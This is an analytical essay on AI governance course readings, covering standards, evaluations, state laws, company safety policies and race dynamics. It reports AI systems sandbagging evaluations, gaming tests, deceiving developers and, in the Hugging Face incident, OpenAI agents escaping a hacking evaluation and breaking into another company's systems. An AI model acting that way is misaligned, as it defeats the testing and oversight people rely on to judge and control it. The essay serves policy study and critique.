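Chips may matter as much to the course as before, but participants now encounter them mainly as part of larger plans. In the exercise, they identify each plan's "hardest dependency". After reading about smuggled servers and Shavit's unsolved problems, a participant could make a good case for chip monitoring as the answer. With only the core reading, they would have to work out its weaknesses from the plans themselves.

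## Standards, evaluations and regulation

Inspecting chips can reveal that a company has trained a very large model, but it can't show whether the model is safe to release or give anyone the power to stop a release. BlueDot covered these problems in the fourth week of its 2023 course. In the readings, a standard sets out what a careful developer should do, an evaluation tests whether a model meets the standard, and a regulator makes compliance compulsory.

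BlueDot Impact's unit page *AI standards and regulations* allows 1 hour 40 minutes for a note on the session's purpose and four readings. One reading is a primer by BlueDot staff, writing as AI Safety Fundamentals. They define standards as formal specifications of best practices, which can influence regulations, and regulations as requirements that governments establish. They argue that regulation could be narrow and enforceable because individual companies were spending over $100 million on cutting-edge AI development, but accept that more efficient training could undermine this approach.

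The other readings are two papers and a talk. The papers share seven authors, including Markus Anderljung, so participants learned the subject largely from one circle of researchers.

### From standards to licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argues that regulation should begin while a model is being developed, because of three problems. A model may have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect or notice. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable. Models also spread quickly. Within a week of Meta announcing LLaMA in February 2023, users had posted the weights online against Meta's terms. A rule that applies only when a hospital or bank uses a model would come too late to address these problems.

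They first propose a process for writing standards. Developers, academics and civil society groups would try out safety practices, the best of these would become national and international standards, and governments could later make them law. Few standards for frontier models existed in 2023, so the paper suggests some. Developers should assess a model's risks, let outside experts test it, and keep checking it after release, for example with a lighter assessment every three months. What they find should determine how they release it:

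| Finding | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that can combine scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor the model, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could predict which pathogens would escape them | Check users' identities, restrict uses and monitor closely |
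| Severe risks that nobody can confidently reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Do not release it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

Next, regulators need information, which they could get through voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers.

The last part of the proposal is enforcement. The mildest form is voluntary certification. A stronger one is a supervisory authority that can investigate developers, publicise violations, fine companies and bar them from the market. The strongest is a licence, which a developer would need before releasing a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. Anderljung and colleagues think developers may also need a licence to build a frontier model, because thieves could steal it before its release and companies may already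 be using it internally. They point out that the United States requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for people who hold certain dangerous pathogens.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licences would suit only the highest-risk activities, and that requiring them for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They thought governments could start on standards and reporting straight away. They also worried that rules written too early would be hard to change later, and that an agency without enough experts would end up depending on the companies it regulates.

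### What evaluators look for

Standards and regulation depend on being able to measure how dangerous a model is. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and alignment evaluations test whether it would be inclined to cause such harm.

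Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and "self-proliferation", a model's ability to break out of its environment, earn money and run copies of itself elsewhere. Some tests already existed in 2023. Google DeepMind had a game called Make-me-say, in which a model tries to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before the models' wider release. Its leader, Beth Barnes, gave the talk that BlueDot assigned, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023), in which she presents evaluations as a promising way to reduce existential risk.

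Alignment is harder to test. A model's statement in a conversation that it does not object to being shut down is little evidence of what it would do if it could actually prevent the shutdown. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Developers would then need very strong controls and very strong evidence of good behaviour before releasing it.

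The paper also explains when to test and what to do with the results:

1. Before a large training run, developers test smaller or earlier models and try to predict what the new one will be able to do.
2. During training, they test at regular intervals. A worrying result should lead them to pause, change the training method or train a weaker model.
3. Before release, the company, outside researchers and independent auditors all test the model. The results inform whether to release it and with which safeguards.
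4. After release, the developer watches how people use the model, designs new tests for anything unexpected, and restricts or withdraws the model if necessary.

The results should also determine how well the company protects the model from theft and what it tells other developers and regulators. In a mature system, a company might need a regulator's or auditor's approval before a risky training run. This approval would amount to the development licence in Anderljung and colleagues' paper.

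### What a passed test leaves open

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can give a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. When a model completes a dangerous task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but they learn much less when it fails.

The main example comes from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. Other researchers then built better scaffolding, the tools and instructions that help a model work through a task. With it, the same model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The first result was accurate for that setup, but a regulator who read it as a measure of the danger would have badly underestimated it.

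Even without better tools, the number of attempts matters. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent. An attacker who can try 50 times will succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

How much this limit matters depends on the threat. For misuse, evaluators need to be better than attackers at finding what a model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle. Evaluators may have versions of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further for the dangerous task. They lose most of that advantage if the weights leak or the company publishes them. A well-funded state may also be better than any evaluator at finding what the model can do.

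Evaluators need to do more than outperform human attackers when the threat is a misaligned system acting on its own, because the system might use abilities that no person has managed to bring out. It might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Training a model on good examples can counter sandbagging on known skills, but nobody has examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

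Many safety plans also depend on early warnings. A company tests a model for a weaker "precursor" ability and, if the model lacks it, assumes it can safely keep scaling for a while. Barnett and Thiergart object that the precursor and the dangerous ability might appear at the same time, or both appear between two scheduled tests. In an earlier paper they argued that developers should state and justify such assumptions openly. Here they add that a company should halt development when a model crosses a conservative limit, at least until the company has a more principled argument for safety.

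Barnett and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt, but others share many of their concerns about evaluations. In the 2023 syllabus, Shevlane and colleagues had already warned that models can have abilities nobody has noticed, that a model might behave well only while being tested, and that people might trust the results too much. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on evaluations, also worries that current methods are not mature enough for the role governments and companies expect them to play. The two sides disagree mainly about whether better testing can fix these problems. It probably can to some extent for misuse, but Barnett and Thiergart have the stronger case on misalignment because nobody has a reliable way to verify what a capable model would do outside a test.

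More recent evidence mostly supports the warnings. In the second unit of the 2026 course, BlueDot Impact assigns the policymakers' summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report concludes that testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A January 2026 post by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises a different problem, which is that evaluators assume a developer finishes training a model, freezes it, tests it and then releases it. If a system continues to learn from its users after release, it may no longer match the version that was tested.

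Tests can themselves be dangerous. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking a hacking evaluation when they escaped. Three years earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had warned of a similar risk, that a poorly managed test for self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation. A law that requires more testing therefore also needs rules about where and how testers run the tests.

### Resilience and existing law

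BlueDot's 2024–25 syllabus relied less on evaluations. Of the four 2023 readings, only *Frontier AI Regulation* remained a core text in BlueDot Impact's *The AI Policy Toolkit*. The primer became optional, and the evaluation paper and Barnes's talk are no longer on that unit's list.

Two of the five core readings are about resilience, which means reducing the damage when a dangerous ability spreads despite the rules. Anderljung and colleagues give the example that companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for sequences from dangerous pathogens. Screening helps even if an evaluator has missed something, and it also works against people who don't use AI. The main weakness of resilience is that defenders have to choose what to protect and pay for it, and they may have to do so before anyone knows which attacks will become easy. Another core reading covers historical cases of technology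 governance and international agreements.

The next unit, BlueDot Impact's *How AI is Governed Today*, covered existing law, which the 2023 week on regulation had hardly touched. Three of its four core readings survey AI regulation around the world, and the fourth is a news article about the veto of SB 1047. The optional readings included a summary of the EU AI Act and material on Chinese regulation, President Biden's executive order and the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Participants could learn from the core surveys which governments were acting, but studying the details of the European law, which has turned out to matter most, took extra time.

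### Auditors, private regulators and insurers

Governments have few people who can evaluate a frontier model. Britain is an exception. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's team as one of the largest of its kind in the world. In 2026, BlueDot Impact lists three optional readings that propose giving much of the evaluation work to private organisations.

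In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage (2026) and many co-authors argue that outsiders cannot reliably tell whether developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. They propose that auditors get secure access to companies' unpublished information, check the companies' claims against it, and assess their practices against a standard. For the testing part of an audit, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that outside evaluators test the model first. The developer then runs its own tests, and the evaluators review these and follow up anything suspicious. Barnett and Thiergart say the evaluators should have the same access as the company's own staff, including to versions of the model without safety training.

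An audit can uncover a false claim or a test that the developer skipped. But it does not overcome the limits of evaluations, and auditors can check only what the standard and their access allow. If the developer pays for the audit, an auditor who finds too many problems may also lose the next contract.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, would go further and have private bodies do the regulating. The government would certify and supervise these bodies. Developers could choose whether to join one, and those that met its requirements would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Several regulators could try different methods and update their rules faster than a legislature can. But they might compete for developers by asking less of them. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that created risky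 securities paid for their ratings. If a private AI regulator were lax, people harmed by misuse of a model would be worse off than without the scheme, because the developer would be protected from some lawsuits.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes a version of this criticism in "Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees". Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and leave the assessment to the insurers. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to test the model properly and to charge careless companies more.

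This works best for harms that an insurer could afford to pay for. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and the policy covers at most $10 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the insurer expects to pay only:

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

The premium would reflect about 2% of the expected harm, and the insurer would have little reason to investigate the rest. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability of one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* acknowledges both difficulties. It calls for new actuarial methods, and for punitive damages to address catastrophes too large to insure. A court could then make a company pay extra for a smaller accident if the same carelessness might have led to a disaster. This would still work only if a smaller accident happened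 first and a victim could prove its cause.

Ball's and Weil's proposals differ most in what the checker stands to lose when it is wrong. Weil's insurer loses money, at least up to the policy limit, while Ball's regulator risks its certification, which is a real penalty only if the government is willing to revoke it. Both systems would need people who can test models well, who are currently scarce everywhere.

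### Checking a company's claims

Officials, auditors and insurers all have to judge what companies say about their own models. The 2026 course teaches this in its first unit.

In the exercise, BlueDot Impact asks participants to read parts of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra as if they had to brief someone important the next day. Participants use a template to evaluate at least one statement about how OpenAI uses the model internally or how its agents communicate with each other. They look at what OpenAI claims, what evidence it gives, and who ran the tests. They also look at what the company displays prominently, where the wording becomes vague, and what a careful reader would expect to find but does not. The unit ends with an exercise on briefings.

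*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends a similar method with three questions: what is the company claiming, what did it test, and do the two match? Suppose a developer writes that its model cannot take over a company's computer network because it failed a hacking test. The claim is about everything the model can do, but the test covered only one set of tools and a certain number of attempts. A good briefing writer would report the failure, leave out "cannot", and ask whether the testers had tried better scaffolding or further training. Someone who applied this method to GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score would have known not to rely on the score.

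This exercise is probably the most useful part of the course for a future civil servant, because it will still apply when the models and laws have changed. But a reader can only notice a gap in a system card, not fill it. Comparing several cards helps. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. Checking whether the statements are true, however, requires access to the company.

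### What became law

None of the four laws aimed most directly at frontier developers requires a licence. The EU AI Act goes furthest and is the closest to the supervisory authority that Anderljung and colleagues describe. It requires companies to evaluate their most powerful models, including with adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Three American states rely more on requiring companies to publish and report information.

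*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises California's rules for staff at AI companies. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP also covers developers that have only begun to train a model of that size. Covered developers with large revenues face stricter requirements. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, describes New York's law. The European column follows the text of the EU AI Act.

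| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 for new models | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Strictest duties apply to | General-purpose models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and keep models secure | Publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers | Register and publish a safety framework |
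| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Independent auditing, an idea from BlueDot's optional readings, is therefore already law in one state, but it will be some time before anyone can tell how demanding the audits are.

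The fines differ greatly in size. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a 3% fine would be $600 million, while a single violation in California would cost at most $1 million, or 0.005% of turnover. Such a company would hardly notice the Californian fine, so California's law has to rely mainly on publicity, whistleblowers and the threat of repeated penalties.

In the 2023 model, experts from many organisations would agree on a standard before governments made it binding. The American laws mostly let each company write its own safety framework and then hold it to what it has published, so a company that promises little has few commitments it could violate. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines this arrangement and what the frameworks of 12 companies commit them to do.

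The EU's AI Act allows officials to classify a model as a systemic risk because of its "high impact capabilities". Apollo Research (2024), which evaluates models, pointed out in November 2024 that nobody had yet specified these capabilities, so evaluators had to guess which tests they would need. In the meantime, developers at least had the Act's numerical compute threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had already warned that a legal duty to evaluate models does little until people agree on good evaluations.

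Reporting rules can also miss important events. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Agents that escape from a test and break into another company's computers may hurt nobody. Another part of the definition, which includes some cases of models deceiving their developers, might still cover them, but the injury requirement helps explain why lawyers were unsure whether anyone had to report the Hugging Face incident. Lawmakers wrote the rule for disasters, but regulators who want early warnings also need reports of escapes that do no serious harm.

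### Whether licences protect the leading companies

A common objection to licensing is that it would protect the companies that already lead the field. Testing, security staff and lawyers cost a small company almost as much as a large one. If getting a licence costs $10 million, a company that spends $1 billion on a model pays 1% extra, while a start-up that spends $20 million pays 50% extra. Established companies also employ the experts whom an inexperienced regulator will consult.

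The objection is more pointed because *Frontier AI Regulation* had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have been among the first companies to obtain licences. OpenAI also published the paper on its website, as *Frontier AI regulation* (2023). These ties are a reason to read the proposal carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong. The authors also included academics and researchers at independent institutes, and a paper written only to protect large companies would probably not have recommended giving regulators the power to keep those companies out of the market.

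Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that licensing could concentrate power. They reply that governments should require licences only for the most dangerous models and help smaller developers with the costs. They also say that regulators should be able to act against companies that abuse a dominant position, and that officials should have to wait before taking jobs in the industry they oversaw. They think small companies might even benefit, by building products on a large model whose developer had already dealt with the main risks.

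The last argument applies to companies that want to use someone else's frontier model, but not to those that want to compete with it. The other safeguards depend on an expert and independent regulator, and the objectors doubt there will be one. Their case is stronger if the danger from frontier models is modest, since licensing would then reduce competition for little benefit. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, it might be acceptable, or even desirable, for fewer companies to be able to build such models.

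California and New York chose a simpler solution and reserved their strictest rules for companies with over $500 million in revenue. Start-ups avoid most of the compliance costs, which largely answers the objection about incumbents. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory with no products could train a very capable model long before it earned that much.

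## Company safety policies as course readings

American state laws on frontier AI mostly hold a company to a safety framework it wrote itself, so anyone judging those laws has to read company documents closely. BlueDot assigned such documents in 2023, 2024–25 and 2026. Over that time, the readings changed from statements of good intentions to detailed policies, and BlueDot now asks participants to question what they read.

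### Statements of intent

In *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, company texts took up part of a single hour. The six core readings for the seventh week included OpenAI's Charter, OpenAI's announcement of its "capped-profit" company and Holden Karnofsky's advice to AI companies.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI explained that it needed far more money and had created a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. In his essay, Karnofsky advised companies to work on alignment and security, avoid hype, and prepare their boards, staff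 and investors for decisions that might cost them money.

The Charter's promise states when OpenAI would act and what it would do, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival had good values and how likely the rival was to succeed, so an outsider could hardly show that OpenAI had broken the promise. The profit cap was more concrete, but OpenAI gave it up in 2025 when it reorganised as a public benefit corporation. A course participant in 2023 could learn what OpenAI hoped to do, but had little to check its conduct against.

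Unit 6 of BlueDot Impact's 2024–25 course is devoted to company safety policies and allows 2 hours 30 minutes for six core readings. Two explain responsible scaling policies, Anthropic's name for its rules on when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. Another covers unusual company structures, and a fourth, "Can Preparedness Frameworks Pull Their Weight?", uses OpenAI's name for a similar policy in its title. "The Checklist", by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, describes what an AI company would have to get right. The optional readings include the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which grades companies, and Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments.

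A shorter version, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, cut the time to 1 hour 20 minutes and dropped "The Checklist" and one of the explanations of scaling policies. The first proposal for governing AI in BlueDot's *Unit 7* is Karnofsky's "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction". By then, BlueDot was presenting the idea behind company policies as something governments might use too.

### How an if-then commitment works

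An if-then commitment is a company's promise not to go ahead without certain protections if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Painter's *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* describes frontier safety policies as sets of conditional red lines.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for each type of danger. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing risk and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical threshold.

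1. **Capability threshold.** For cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains, Critical means that a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.
2. **Test.** In August OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be this capable, which it announced in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It ran more evaluations and concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.
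3. **Required safeguard.** OpenAI said it was securing its research environments and expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning. The new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.
4. **Halt.** If OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, its framework tells it to "halt further development".

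The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI sets the threshold, runs the tests, writes the standard for adequacy and decides whether it has met that standard. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

This is still a large improvement on the Charter. An outsider can ask what evidence changed the assessment of Astra from "might" to "does" in two weeks, and whether the safeguards were in place before training continued. Under the Charter, nobody had reason to expect answers to such questions.

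### What twelve companies promise

In 2026 BlueDot assigns the introduction to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and its sections on capability thresholds and on halting development. The survey compares the safety policies of 12 companies. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
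| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies plan to update their policies, but Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI have no conditions for halting development. Counting the other eight as having such conditions is generous, because the passage METR quotes from Google DeepMind gives examples of when further development would be acceptable but contains no promise to stop otherwise.

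A precise threshold can also be weak. xAI's rule is to release a model only if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This is easier to check than a vague promise to deploy only honest models, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, names six of these companies that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu. METR adds that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it.

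### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Companies often revise their safety policies, sometimes when a model is close to a threshold. Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to follow because the company keeps a public log of changes.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But it narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3, Anthropic's third level of safeguards, had to stop. It excluded sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, whereas the previous version excluded only the most sophisticated state insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft.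 This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 requirements in May 2025, the same month it first put them into effect.

Version 3.0 came out in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. Under the old policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model needed safeguards the company could not provide. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

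What Anthropic recommends for developers can differ greatly from what it plans to do itself. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers protect it even against well-funded attackers, which would probably require about level 4 on a RAND security scale. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the threat.

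Anthropic does still commit to delays, but they depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay as needed until it does |
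| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay if a careless rival is equally advanced. Dafoe worried about this kind of race in 2018, and a promise to stop would matter most in that case. Anthropic says it may pause anyway and would strongly consider doing so, but an outsider cannot hold it to that.

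The term "highly capable" has been hard to pin down as well. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration seems likely. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year:

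3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the pace would fit two years of such progress into one:

9 × 9 = 81

Effective scale would then grow about 81-fold in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, if AI systems doing research made up for a chip shortage that would otherwise have halved the pace, they would be doing much of the work without meeting the threshold. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been difficult to define.

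Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July the company narrowed internal access to the full reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise worthless. That goes too far, because companies do spend money and effort on these safeguards, and Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. But a promise that a company can withdraw when competition makes it hard to keep is weak evidence of how the company will behave in a race. Similarly, OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements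 if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Other companies have also kept revising their policies. Google DeepMind published a new version in April 2026, according to *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, as Astra approached the Critical threshold. A rewrite at that point may fix a rule that no longer suits the technology or remove one that has become inconvenient, and readers need both versions to tell which.

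METR's survey dates from December 2025, so its section on halting development quotes Anthropic's promise to pause training, which Anthropic replaced two months later. Participants who read only that section won't learn about the change. BlueDot could solve this by also assigning Anthropic's page on competitors and asking participants what changed.

### Reading a system card beside an outside account

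BlueDot Impact updated its exercise on system cards in 2026. In an earlier version, *Unit 1*, the main reading was Anthropic's card for a model called Mythos Preview, and another Anthropic card was optional. Participants now read OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra alongside METR's independent investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents.

BlueDot Impact allows 50 minutes for two readings, one from METR and one from OpenAI. Participants read the main findings and limitations of the METR text. They read the OpenAI text's safety overview and its sections on internal use, unintended communication between agents, and how well people can monitor the model.

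The second document makes this exercise much better because it helps participants find what is missing from the card. They can look for one of METR's findings in the card and compare the wording. If the finding isn't there, they can check the limitations METR lists to see how firm it was.

Several findings support teaching people to read this way. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims from Hugging Face model cards and from reports by HELM, a project that compares models. Only 38.1% of the claims had good support. Among safety claims, 26.3% had good support and 28.1% had no adequate support. Most Hugging Face model cards are far shorter than a frontier company's system card, so these percentages may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Simula, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that the model had become worse at handling self-harm risks, but did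 so quietly, under a reassuring headline. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 reported similar declines.

BlueDot calls METR's investigation "the closest thing to an independent account", which seems fair, but METR is not a complete outsider. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and on when they can publish. Inside access should help METR find more, but it also gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. METR also wrote the survey of company policies, so two of the course's main checks on companies come from one organisation. An optional video by 80,000 Hours draws on disclosures beyond METR's report.

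### Whether the course adopts the companies' view

A course that relies on company documents might teach participants to see AI as the companies do. Some of the people behind the courses and their readings also have close ties to those companies. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind, maintained BlueDot's alignment curriculum while at OpenAI, where he worked on the governance team. Two of his introductions to machine learning were core readings in the 2023 governance course. Karnofsky, whose work BlueDot assigned in 2023 and 2024–25, helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies. He joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite that ended its promise to pause. Educators who hope to place participants at AI companies also have some reason not to offend them. BlueDot Impact's course page lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first among the places where its alumni work, ahead of regulators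 such as the European Commission.

The worry applies best to the 2023 course, where, judging by their titles, none of the other readings in that week examined whether OpenAI was keeping its promises. It applies poorly to the 2026 course, in which BlueDot tells participants to look for what a company has buried or left vague. In the first discussion, participants play members of a government-backed oversight board, and an optional reading covers how governments can follow through on companies' safety assessments.

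*Four Observations on AI Evaluations from BlueDot Unit 3*, a post by a participant in BlueDot's technical course, argues that company safety frameworks inherit every gap in the evaluations they rely on. It compares AI evaluation to cryptography in the early 1980s, when the field had many techniques but no shared definition of a sound one.

Even a reader who distrusts a company's claims can accept its list of dangers. The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. In METR's table of the threats each policy covers, only Cohere and NVIDIA mention unlawful discrimination, and no company lists the danger that its own leaders might use AI to gain power. Anthropic comes closest, recommending that the industry's controls on the most capable models restrict even a company's chief executive.

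The policies are also written on the assumption that development will continue once the right safeguards exist, which supporters of a moratorium dispute. BlueDot covers concentrated power and moratoria in other units, so the course as a whole does not adopt the companies' view. The course still depends on the companies for information, because METR can investigate only what a company lets it see.

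### What companies now ask of governments

If no company will commit to stopping alone, the obvious alternative is a law that binds them all. Anthropic says in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern every relevant developer. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for such a law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five:

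1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. Governments can slow the frontier, including by blocking risky training.

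The first two resemble rules that some governments already have, while the last two go well beyond them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for common rules on transparency, stronger public institutions to test models before release, and government help in pacing development, though OpenAI had not yet published detailed proposals on pacing.

Anthropic has also taken some steps without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed training its next model. Amodei said the delay was at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. A company that has given up a promise to slow down can evidently still do so, but it chooses when and for how long.

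*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) responds to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A company in the lead may benefit from rules that keep competitors from catching up.

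Some of Amodei's proposals serve that interest better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small rival proportionately more. But a compulsory wait before using a much stronger model would restrict whichever company had one first, which could well be Anthropic, and would give competitors time to catch up. The wait is therefore harder to dismiss as self-serving than the audits and risk assessments. Details such as who decides that a model is "much stronger" would still matter, and Karpf's objection applies fully if the company that built the model decides.

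## International coordination and the AI race

A law that made every American company wait before using a much stronger model would not bind companies in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In 2026, BlueDot assigns this draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The courses teach that coordination is difficult because each state gains by moving faster, although both may lose if both do.

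### The race as a game

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. The numbers are only an illustration.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

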